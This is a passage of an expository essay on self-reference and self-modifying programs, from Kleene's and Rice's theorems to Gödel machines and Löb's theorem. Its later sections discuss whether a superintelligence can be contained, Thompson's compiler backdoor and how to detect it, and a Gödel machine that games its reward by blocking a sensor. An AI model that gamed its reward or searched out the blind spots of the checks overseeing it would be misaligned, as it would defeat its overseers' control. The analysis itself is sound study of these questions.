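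The proof needs one tool, a function s that edits programs. Given a program p with two inputs and a text x, s(p, x) is the program with one input that runs p with x as its first input. Producing it is a matter of replacing the line "ask for the first input" with "let the first input be x", which a computer can easily do. In particular, s(x, x) is the program that runs x on its own text. The proof then goes as follows:

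1. Let a be a program that takes two inputs, x and y, and computes g(s(x, x), y). There is such a program because both g and s are computable.
2. Let e = s(a, a).
3. By the definition of s, running e on y means running a on the inputs a and y.
4. By the definition of a, the result is g(s(a, a), y).
5. Since s(a, a) is e, the result is g(e, y).

The Python quine has the same structure. Its template corresponds to a, and the operation `s % s`, which inserts the template into itself, corresponds to s(a, a). The program contains most of its text as data and rebuilds the rest without looking up its own source.

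Self-reference can also provide recursion in a language that has no built-in support for it. Turing's theoretical machines of 1936 have no instruction for calling a procedure by name, but they can still compute the factorial function recursively. Let g(x, n) be 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times the result of running the program x on n − 1. Kleene's recursion theorem provides a program e that computes g(e, n) for every n, so e computes the factorial function. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains that the theorem got its name because it shows that any programming language that meets a few basic conditions allows recursion, whether or not its designers included it.

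Many functions can satisfy a recursive equation, even though the program made from it has only one behaviour. *The Recursion Theorem* gives the example bad(x) = bad(x + 1). A function that always returns 7 satisfies this equation, as does one that always returns 12, and so do infinitely many others. An interpreter that runs the equation as a program never finishes, because it needs bad(1) to find bad(0), bad(2) to find bad(1), and so on.

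Hartley Rogers's variant of Kleene's theorem concerns programs that alter other programs. Let f be any computable method of turning one program into another, such as a virus that rewrites every program it reaches. Then some program e behaves exactly as its altered version f(e) does. To prove this, let g(x, y) be the output of the altered program f(x) on the input y, and apply Kleene's theorem to g. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that e and f(e) need only behave alike, so the virus may still have changed the program's text. The unaffected program can also be one that does nothing useful. If the virus makes programs add 1 to whatever they return, a program that runs forever without returning anything is unaffected.

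### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

With a program that has access to its own text, it takes only a few lines to prove that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. Take the sorting specification again, which requires the output to contain exactly the input's items in ascending order. Suppose someone claims to have a decider for it, a program D that takes the text of any program, always stops, and correctly outputs "yes" if that program sorts every list and "no" if it does not. By Kleene's theorem there is a program e that does the following with any list:

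1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs D on that text.
3. If D outputs "yes", it returns the empty list. If D outputs "no", it sorts the list by insertion sort and returns the result.

If D outputs "yes", then e always returns the empty list, so it does not sort. If D outputs "no", then e sorts every list correctly. D is wrong about e in both cases, so no such decider can exist.

We can replace sorting in this argument with any other property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. In the third step, e then runs a program that lacks the property if D outputs "yes" and one that has it if D outputs "no". This general result is called Rice's theorem, after the logician Henry Gordon Rice. The theorem implies that no program can decide for every program whether that program ever outputs the number 7, whether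 it always returns the same answer, or whether it returns an answer for every input.

The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is a special case. Here e stops at once if D outputs that it will run forever, and runs forever if D outputs that it will stop. A halting decider could settle the Collatz conjecture. A programmer could write a search that runs the decider on steps(1), steps(2), steps(3) and so on, and stops at the first call that never returns. Running the decider on the search itself would then show whether such a call exists.

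No single method can settle, for all rules of the same type as the Collatz rule, whether every starting number leads to 1. Such rules divide a number by something and then multiply and add, depending on the remainder. *Up or down at every integer* (2026), a paper on these rules, cites a 2007 paper titled *The undecidability of the generalized Collatz problem*. The result leaves open whether someone can settle the question for the 3n + 1 rule, and nobody has shown that the Collatz conjecture itself is beyond proof.

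Rice's theorem has limits that popular accounts often leave out:

- It does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print".
- It does not apply to questions with a time limit. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps.
- It rules out a method that always gives both answers. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show this. The difficulty is with a program that is still running after a year.
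- It concerns programs with unlimited storage. A machine with a fixed number of states and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever.

In principle, then, the halting problem is solvable for any real computer. The Manchester computer that Turing described had roughly 2 to the power 165,000 states, so it could take up to that many steps for a state to repeat. The universe will not last that long, so a theoretical machine with unlimited memory is a better guide to what people can find out.

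### What people can still prove

Rice's theorem means that for every supposed decider there is some program it gets wrong or never finishes with. It does not imply that there is a program nobody can understand, and it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The proof that the factorial function always stops takes one sentence, and *Week 9* contains a proof that insertion sort is correct for every list.

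Programmers can also write programs in a way that makes it possible to prove they stop. One method is to use a language that allows recursion only when some quantity, such as n in the factorial, gets smaller with every call and cannot fall forever. Every program in such a language stops, but some useful programs are hard or impossible to write in it. The steps function would not be allowed, since nobody knows of a quantity that always falls from one call to the next.

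Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, uses a similar method on a large scale. Users can add their own code to its kernel (unrelated to Lean's), the central part of the system, where a faulty program could do great damage. According to a presentation by the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab, Linux runs this code only after a checker proves that the code will stop, contains no illegal operations and uses the kernel's memory safely.

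Suppose the contradictory program e runs the checker on its own text, does something unsafe if the checker approves it, and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker cannot approve e, because e would then be unsafe. So it rejects e, which then does nothing and is safe. This error is acceptable because a checker must never approve an unsafe program but may reject anything it cannot prove safe, whereas a decider must be right about every program. By Rice's theorem, every reliable checker of this type has to reject some safe programs. Programmers can usually rewrite a rejected program in a form that passes.

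Proofs of this sort used to take so much work that people attempted them only for small or critical programs, but that is changing. *who watches the watchers*, a blog post, quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, on a project in which ten AI agents built an implementation of the widely used compression library zlib and proved it correct, without human help along the way.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the usual safeguard is to have versions of Lean's kernel written in several programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. A presentation by Lean (2026) also recommends comparing independent kernels to expose bugs. But according to Lean's release notes for July 2026, although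 the separate checker nanoda did not have the bug behind the false disproof, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit that bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Independent checkers therefore offer more protection against accidental errors than against someone who is looking for an error in each checker.

### Is containing a superintelligence uncomputable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from these theorems in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume that such an agent would have a program that includes every program a universal machine can run, on input that may be as complex as the state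 of the world. Strict containment would require simulating this program, which they consider infeasible in both theory and practice.

No test can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, because such a test would also solve the halting problem. If an instruction that harms people is added to the end of any harmless program T, the combined program does harm if T stops and none if T runs forever. Testing the combined program for harm would therefore show whether T stops.

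This reasoning is valid, but it does not support the paper's title. The same reasoning shows that no method can decide for every program whether it will delete the user's files, yet people do not conclude that no spreadsheet program can be trusted. Someone who wants to contain a superintelligence needs a guarantee only about the program they intend to run, and they can refuse any program without one. In the example, a cautious checker would reject the combined program whenever it could not prove that T runs forever, which would exclude some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through.

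Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a superintelligence is not an ordinary program, because it could run any other program, including ones that it writes itself or finds in the world. A proof about it would have to cover everything it might later run. This is a serious practical problem, but the ability to run any program does not make it insoluble. An ordinary laptop has the same ability, apart from its limited storage. If an interpreter has no instruction for sending data over a network, it will not send any, whatever program it runs, and examining the interpreter alone is enough to prove this. Similarly, if a machine cuts off every program after an hour, we know that each one will stop without having to solve the halting problem.

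Such guarantees cover less than people would want. A proof about an interpreter's instructions does not cover what users do after reading its output, or what happens if the hardware doesn't match the proof's description of it. No one has a definition of "harm" exact enough for a checker to use, and even much simpler properties of a large trained network's answers would be hard to prove. These are good reasons to doubt that people could contain a superintelligence and still get much use out of it. They come from the difficulty of specifying harm and analysing very large programs, not from the halting problem. The halting problem would remain even if both difficulties disappeared, but it would not prevent anyone from running only programs they had proved safe.

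*Paradigms for computation*, an essay from an online forum, questions the relevance of these theorems on different grounds. It argues that the classical theory of computation deals with fixed programs that must always be right, and is a rather poor description of machines that learn and are usually right. It points out that a big enough table of answers solves the halting problem for inputs up to any fixed size, since there are only finitely many programs up to a given length and each either stops or does not. But there is no general method for filling in the table. The essay's better argument is that a predictor need not be perfect to be useful. An experienced programmer can often see that a loop will never end, and a trained model might learn to do the same. Whether "usually right" is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It may be fine for finding bugs, but a containment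 test that fails once in ten thousand times is much less reassuring, particularly if the program under test can search for the cases the test gets wrong.

### Language models that call themselves

Recursion has recently become a way of running language models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed letting a model call itself on parts of its input. The full text stays outside the model. The model writes code to search and divide the text, passes a piece and a question about it to a new call, and combines the answers. Zhang and his colleagues reported that the method handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the context window, and that on shorter inputs it also did better than the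 same models without recursion.

Later work has examined the model's context at each step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate context for a smaller problem, solves it there and returns only the answer to the call that needed it. As with the factorial, the calls form a stack of frames, but each frame holds text, and the model reads only the top one. The paper's main claim, stated in its title, is that such models can apply what they have learned to problems outside the range of their training. A plausible reason is that a long problem that would be unfamiliar as a whole may break down into short, familiar pieces, just as factorial(1000) uses the same types of step as factorial(4).

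The programmer who wrote the factorial function fixed the smaller problem in advance, as n − 1, and could therefore prove that the calls would end. A recursive language model chooses the smaller problems itself, using parameters that nobody wrote, and nothing in the method ensures that they are smaller. A model could pass on the same question in different words, and the next call could do so again. Developers can guarantee that the process stops by limiting the depth or the number of calls, but the answer may still be wrong. Because each call returns only its answer, someone who wants to find the source of a mistake several levels down has to keep the text of every frame.

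## Programs that change their own code or other programs' code

A recursive program can call itself thousands of times, and a quine can print its whole text, without either of them changing a single instruction. Self-modification is a program's changing of the instructions that it will later carry out. A program does this by writing to the positions that hold its instructions, as it would to any others. Programs differ in how much they change:

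1. **Data.** Nearly every program changes the numbers and texts it works on, such as the running total of a bill.
2. **Parameters.** Samuel's checkers program changed the weights in its scoring formula, and therefore its moves, but the lines that calculated the score stayed the same.
3. **New code.** A program can write instructions that did not exist before and then run them. Python's `exec` command runs any text as code.
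4. **Existing code.** A program can overwrite instructions that it already has. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile, would do this, as do coding agents that edit their own source.
5. **The interpreter.** A program can change the rules by which its instructions are read.

Only the last three count as self-modification under the definition. But the boundary between parameters and code depends on what one regards as the interpreter. If one regards a trained network's weights as its program, then training rewrites the program.

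### A loop that changes its own instruction

In Turing's example from 1950, the instruction 6809430217 adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302. Suppose that positions 6809, 6810 and 6811 hold the numbers 5, 8 and 2, and that position 4302 starts at 0. The following loop adds up the list with a single ADD instruction:

```
0100   6809430217
0101   add 1,000,000 to the number in position 0100
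0102   stop if position 0100 now holds 6812430217; otherwise go to 0100
```

Adding a million to the ADD instruction raises its first four digits by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Those four digits give the position of the number to add.

| Pass | Instruction in position 0100 | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6809430217 | 5 |
| 2 | 6810430217 | 13 |
| 3 | 6811430217 | 15 |

Programmers of early computers often wrote loops that changed the address in an instruction on each pass. Later machines had index registers, which hold a number that the machine adds to the address while it carries out the instruction, so the instruction itself could stay the same.

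The programmer planned every change in this loop, so self-modification does not by itself take a program beyond anyone's intentions, but it does make mistakes easier to make. If someone runs the loop again without restoring the first instruction, it starts at position 6812, misses the stopping test and continues past the end of the list.

### 3-Lisp and the tower of interpreters

In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith described 3-Lisp, a language in which a program can access its own interpreter. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) explains that a program in such a language can deal with how it is being run as well as with its ordinary subject. According to *3-lisp*, a short account with code, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs that one, and so on forever. A special type of procedure runs one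 level above the code that called it and can treat that code's variables and remaining work as data. A program could, for instance, change the rule for division during a run, so that `7 / 2` gives 3 before the change and 3.5 after it.

A computer cannot run an infinite tower of interpreters, but it can create each level only when a program accesses it. Until then, that level behaves exactly like the standard interpreter. Bawden's *Reification without Evaluation* argues that anyone can build such a tower with common sense and one simple trick. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the tower without using reflection. An ordinary program that never changes can therefore run a program that changes its own interpreter.

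### Turing's puzzle and the fixed interpreter

Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation can change as it learns, when they should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes more modest rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it. The parallel is imperfect, since people can also amend the Constitution.

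In the summing loop, the permanent rule is that the control reads the number at the current position, carries out the operation it stands for and moves on. The number in position 0100 is a temporary rule. This distinction leads to an argument that self-modification adds no computing power:

1. Take any self-modifying program P. Write an interpreter U that keeps the whole of P, both its instructions and its data, in one long list.
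2. U reads the entry at P's current position and does what it says. If the entry says to change an instruction of P, U changes the corresponding item in its list.
3. U then finds P's next position and repeats the process.
4. U gives the same output as P for every input, but U's own text never changes.

So a fixed program can compute anything that a self-modifying program can, though probably more slowly. If P also changes its interpreter, U can keep that interpreter in the list too. The argument holds as long as some lowest level follows fixed rules that a program can carry out, and on an ordinary computer the processor is that level.

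### Reiter's flowcharts

In *On Self-Modifying Programs*, Raymond Reiter (1972) took it for granted that self-modification cannot enlarge the class of computable functions. He studied how it affects the flow of control, which is the order in which a program carries out its operations. To study this separately, he used schemata, which are flowcharts whose operations and tests are just letters. An example is "do A, then test p, and if p is true do B", where A, B and p are left unspecified. A schema's only memory is its current place in the flowchart.

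Reiter added instructions that replace one operation with another or change where a jump leads. He proved that every such self-modifying schema has an equivalent fixed one. Suppose a loop performs A and then replaces A with B, so that it performs B on every later pass. A fixed flowchart can do the same with two copies of the instruction, one for A and one for B. Reiter's procedure makes such copies whenever two routes through the flowchart lead to the same instruction with different changes in effect. It always finishes because only finitely many combinations of changes are possible.

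But the fixed flowchart may need a separate copy of an instruction for each combination of operations. A program that can switch each of 20 instructions between two operations has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

The result changes once a program can grow without limit. In Reiter's example, a program repeatedly tests whether q is true. Each time it is, the program creates a new instruction that performs A and adds it to a chain. When q is false, the program runs the chain and stops. If q is true three times before it is false, the program performs A four times. No fixed flowchart of this type can do this for every number of tests, because a flowchart with finitely many places cannot keep an unlimited count.

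This is consistent with the fixed-interpreter argument. An ordinary program can store the count in a variable and perform A that many times, while Reiter's growing program uses its own length as the variable. Self-modification makes a schema more powerful because a schema otherwise has so little memory.

### Reading and proving code that changes

Self-modification makes a program harder to understand by reading it. The listing of the summing loop contains one ADD instruction, but the machine carries out three different ones. A programmer can easily work out the other two here, but this is much harder when the changes depend on input or when one change determines the next. Virus writers exploit this difficulty by encrypting most of a virus, so that the harmful instructions appear in memory only after a short piece of code has decrypted them.

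Many methods for proving programs correct assume that the code stays fixed while it runs. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, dropped this assumption and treated instructions in memory as data. A statement about the program's state then has to specify which instructions the memory contains, along with the usual facts about numbers. For the summing loop, a suitable statement is:

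**At the start of pass k, position 0100 holds 6809430217 + (k − 1) × 1,000,000, and position 4302 holds the sum of the first k − 1 numbers.**

This is true at the start of the first pass, when the sum is 0. If it is true at the start of one pass, the first two instructions make it true at the start of the next. When position 0100 holds 6812430217, k is 4, so the total is the sum of all three numbers. The proof must also show that the total and the list are stored in different positions from the code. Otherwise, adding to the total could overwrite an instruction that the proof relies on.

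The same approach can cover just-in-time compilers, which generate a program's machine code while the program is running. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proved two versions of such a compiler correct, one that generates all the machine code at once and another that generates it as needed. The proof includes a model of the instruction cache, a fast memory that holds copies of instructions. Without such a model, a proof could miss cases where the program has overwritten an instruction but the processor still runs the old copy.

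Rice's theorem still means that no method can decide such properties for every program. But these proofs show that a program can change its code and still meet its programmer's specification, as long as the programmer can state what stays true throughout the changes.

### Can a program outgrow its programmer's vocabulary?

The hope that self-modification could do more than this dates from the early days of computing. An October 1953 article, printed just before one by the mathematician Claude Shannon, pointed out that an operator could teach existing learning programs only what their programmers had in mind. It called for a program that could learn anything the operator chose, and said such a program would presumably "modify and extend itself".

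The Hungarian philosopher George Kampis argued in the 1990s that some systems can change themselves more completely than any program can. He accepted that a Lisp program can rewrite itself only because its interpreter stays the same, and that every computer has some fixed level. But he thought a living cell has no such level, since it produces the molecules that carry out its own processes. He compared the cell to Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players make moves by changing the rules, except that the cell's rules carry themselves out.

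Kampis's main example is a virus in which the same stretch of DNA codes for different proteins, depending on where the reading starts. He called each way of reading a "reading frame". New molecules can create new frames, and those frames lead to further molecules. He conceded that a simulation could include any frame that someone names, but argued that the list would never be complete. He concluded that nobody can give rules for such a system in advance.

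This does not follow from an endless supply of frames. A finite rule can generate infinitely many cases, as the rule "add 1" generates all the whole numbers, and one fixed interpreter can run infinitely many programs. If the molecules follow fixed chemical laws that a program can calculate, a program that applies those laws will produce every new reading frame, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Kampis would have to show that the laws are not computable, or that there are no fixed laws. He mostly assumes this when he treats the cell's changing context as something that no finite definition can capture.

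In *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, Susan Stepney and Tim Hoverd discuss a simulation of birds, each of which reacts only to nearby birds. Flocks appear on the screen, although the program defines "bird" but not "flock". Stepney and Hoverd propose adding code that detects such patterns, creates a definition of "flock" while the simulation runs, and changes the birds' code so that they react to flocks. The same process could then change the detecting and defining code. They argue that a simulation must be able to change its basic concepts in this way to keep producing new kinds of things. When they wrote the paper, they had designed the system but not yet built a prototype.

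Stepney and Hoverd would allow changes to some of the virtual machine that runs the simulation, but not to the constraints it imposes, because an unconstrained system might modify itself out of existence. *Embodied genomes and metaprogramming*, by Hickinbotham, Stepney and colleagues, likewise gives the virtual machine the role of physics. The code that runs on it can change, but no change should be able to crash the virtual machine.

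The fixed-interpreter argument therefore applies to both designs, so a program that never changes could produce everything they produce. Self-modification might still make some results much more likely, and the claim that it is necessary is probably better understood this way. The dissenters are also right that a complete description in advance may be of little use. A listing of the virtual machine and the starting code determines every flock that will form, but it does not contain the concept of a flock. A programmer who knows the listing perfectly may be unable to predict flocks without running the simulation, and would not have known to look for them.

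### Thompson's compiler

Programs also change other programs. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code. Most people who check software read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how someone could abuse this trust. The attacker first adds a rule to the compiler's source so that whenever the compiler translates the program that checks users' passwords, it inserts code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the source could still find this rule, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both rules into the new compiler whenever it translates its own source.

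The attacker then compiles this source, installs the result and deletes both rules from the source. The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the rules back whenever someone uses it to build a new version of the compiler. It can do this because, like a quine, it contains a description of the code it has to reproduce.

People can detect the attack with a second, unrelated compiler. They use it to compile the suspect compiler's clean source, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the source fully determines the output, the final output should match what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A difference is reason for suspicion, while a match is reassuring unless both compilers contain the same trap.

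The attacker wants the secret password and understands it completely, but the people who run the system do not want it, and it does not appear in the source code they read. Whether a behaviour goes beyond what was intended therefore depends on whose intention one means.

### Self-copying programs from random ones

The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes and gave the programs no score, yet self-copying programs appeared that nobody had written. In earlier experiments of this type, people usually wrote the first copier. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the biologist Thomas Ray did so for Tierra, a system in which programs competed for memory and processor time, and that some of their descendants became parasites.

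The main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. The language was a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In this version, ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, and the rest do nothing when executed. Some commands copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, called an epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program, then split the result and returned both halves to the population. Since code and data shared the same bytes, a program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. The computer also changed a small proportion of bytes at random.

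In about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this largely from how well the whole population compressed, because many copies of one text take up much less space than random bytes do. One of the copiers contained this loop:

```
[{.>]
```

The brackets repeat the commands between them. These commands move the writing position one step back, copy a byte from the reading position to the writing position, and move the reading position one step forward. The loop thus writes its program backwards into the partner. The copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

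Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran several controls to find out how the copiers arose. Copiers took over about as often without random mutations. Within 128 epochs, they took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22 percent of runs that started with a hand-written copier. The researchers concluded that self-copying arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, and that neither mutation nor the chance presence of a copier at the start could explain it.

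Later work has weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, whose authors include two from the earlier paper, developed a test that detects individual copiers before they take over. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations to see whether enough of the original survives. With this test, they compared interacting programs with programs drawn at random:

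| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that programs wrote shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier to place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. The researchers chose it knowing how copying works, so the result in the last row is partly due to their design. But making half the bytes commands takes little insight, and that alone was already about ten times faster than letting programs interact. Interaction is therefore a fairly poor way to find the first copier, although it beats a uniform random search. A takeover still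 requires interaction, because a program can spread only by writing its copy over another program.

The choice of language also strongly affects whether self-copying programs take over. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, nearly all runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no takeovers in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they managed to write in it took 60 bytes. Nobody specified self-copying in the successful experiments, but the designers had supplied commands that made a copier short enough to arise. The researchers were looking for copiers, though they did not foresee the details. They were also able to understand how copiers arose. By attaching a label to every byte, they traced the first copier in one run to a single program at epoch 2,355.

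Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial, such as a quadratic, to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was always allowed to interact, while one that failed was allowed to interact 30 percent of the time. Programs were not copied as a reward for success, so they still had to contain their own method of copying themselves.

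The first copiers to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of tasks solved fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. Later copiers used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for the task. These compact copiers eventually took over even without tasks, because mutations damaged them less often, but they took over faster with tasks. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and similar ones, programs evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. These programs consistently took over when there were tasks, but without tasks they had still not done so after ten million epochs.

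## Self-modification justified by proof

Programmers can prove that self-modifying code meets its specification if they know in advance what changes it will make. When a program designs its own changes, nobody can list them beforehand, so the program would have to establish that its successor will still do what people wanted. The strictest way to ensure this is to allow only changes that the program has first proved to be improvements.

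### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that follows this rule and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program starts with two parts that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, however poor. The proof searcher searches for a rewrite of the whole program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A rewrite can replace either part or both.

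A formula called the utility function defines what counts as an improvement. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the machine's last step. The proof searcher works from axioms, statements assumed without proof. They specify the initial program, how each instruction changes the machine's state, how the surroundings may respond to the machine's outputs, and the rewards, costs and utility function. They also include the usual mathematics of numbers and probability. The program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own text.

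The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs, called proof techniques. A technique can add a line to its proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current state. This keeps invalid steps out of the proof.
2. The technique also writes down a possible rewrite, called the *switchprog*.
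3. An instruction called *check* tests whether the last line of the proof states that u is higher if the machine switches to this rewrite at a certain time t₁ than if it does not.
4. If so, and if t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the *switchprog*, which may overwrite the solver, the proof searcher and even the axioms. Otherwise the search continues.

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now has a higher utility than continuing to search, including anything the search might still find. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, every switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for another one. The theorem also covers later rewrites by the successor, because the utility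 of switching includes their effects.

Under the theorem, a switch that Schmidhuber calls "globally optimal" is optimal only compared with the results of the machine's own further search, not with the best program anyone could write. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it keeps its poor solver forever, and the theorem still holds.

Consistency is also not enough in practice, because consistent axioms can be false. An axiom might state that a memory cell keeps its value until an instruction changes it, even though the cell sometimes flips in hot weather. The machine could then crash after making a rewrite that it had proved useful. Schmidhuber suggests describing unreliable hardware with probabilities, but then someone has to get those probabilities right.

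The utility function can be wrong too. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If an engineer connects those bits to a sensor that detects a clean floor, the best provable rewrite may be one that makes the machine block the sensor. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments a machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb". For example, if all the reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

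Finally, the machine has to find the proofs in time. The initial search gives each proof technique w a share of the computing time proportional to a probability P(w), which is lower for longer techniques. If w takes f steps to produce a proof, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber describes this as optimal up to a constant factor, because P(w) does not depend on how hard the problem is. But a technique that is 100 bits long could have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the factor about 10³⁰. The machine may later speed up its search, but it has to find the first proof with the initial one.

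It also has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans "cannot do much either". This is too strong, since people often adopt an improvement because they have tried it. Samuel's checkers program improved through practice without proving anything about its weights.

If someone built a Gödel machine, its programmers would not foresee its rewrites, and people might not understand them even after reading the proofs. If the machine's axioms were true, no rewrite would lower its expected utility, but some could still be unwanted, because the utility function might not capture everything its programmers want.

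Schmidhuber gives an example of a proof that might be easy to find. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, the gain should easily outweigh the short time it takes to make the change. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are good. The machine seems to need a proof that whatever it proves is true, and a theorem from 1955 severely limits such proofs.

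### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved the theorem for any consistent or inconsistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. A theory here means a set of axioms with rules of inference, and φ can be any statement in its language:

**If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.**

According to Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves. A consistent T therefore cannot prove this for every φ, as a general statement of its own reliability.

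The proof uses a self-referential sentence. Write □φ for "T proves φ". By a method similar to Kleene's for programs, one can construct a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

In words, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. It proves □ψ as well, since T can check its own proofs. Combining these, it proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
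2. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this type proves its own consistency is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

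### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent builds successors with the same essential properties as itself, like a pattern that repeats from tile to tile.

Suppose a program called A1 controls a boiler. It takes an action only after proving in the theory T that the action is safe, meaning that the pressure stays below a limit. Its engineers offer a replacement, A2, which follows the same rule with the same theory but runs on a faster processor. Handing over control is itself an action, so A1 must first prove that whatever A2 does will be safe.

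If A1 could foresee every situation that A2 will face, it could check A2's actions one by one, but then A2 would have nothing left to contribute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent is part of its environment and has to work with models that fit inside it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its actions, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. A1 has to argue from the rule that A2 follows:

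1. If A2 performs an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if A2 performs b, then b is safe.

A1 can confirm the first step by reading A2's code. But A1 reasons in T, so it needs T to prove the second step for every possible action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including closing the relief valve with the burner at full power, and T would be useless as a safety test. So if T is a useful test, A1 cannot complete the argument and has to refuse the replacement, even though A2 is exactly as safe as A1.

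In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver explains that delegating is harder than approving a single action, because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the second might make. He adds that a machine about to rewrite itself cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound, so the problem arises even if its successor reasons in the same way.

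This is more awkward than the rejections that Rice's theorem makes unavoidable, because A1 rejects precisely the successors that decide the way it does. Rewriting A2 does not help as long as A2 acts on whatever T proves.

### Weaker theories and other logics

The engineers, unlike A1, can approve A2 if they believe that T is reliable. Their reasoning uses a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. Repeating this step gives a series:

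T₀ = T
Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ plus, for every statement φ, "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ"

An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈, and so on. After a hundred replacements, the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer approve a successor of this type.

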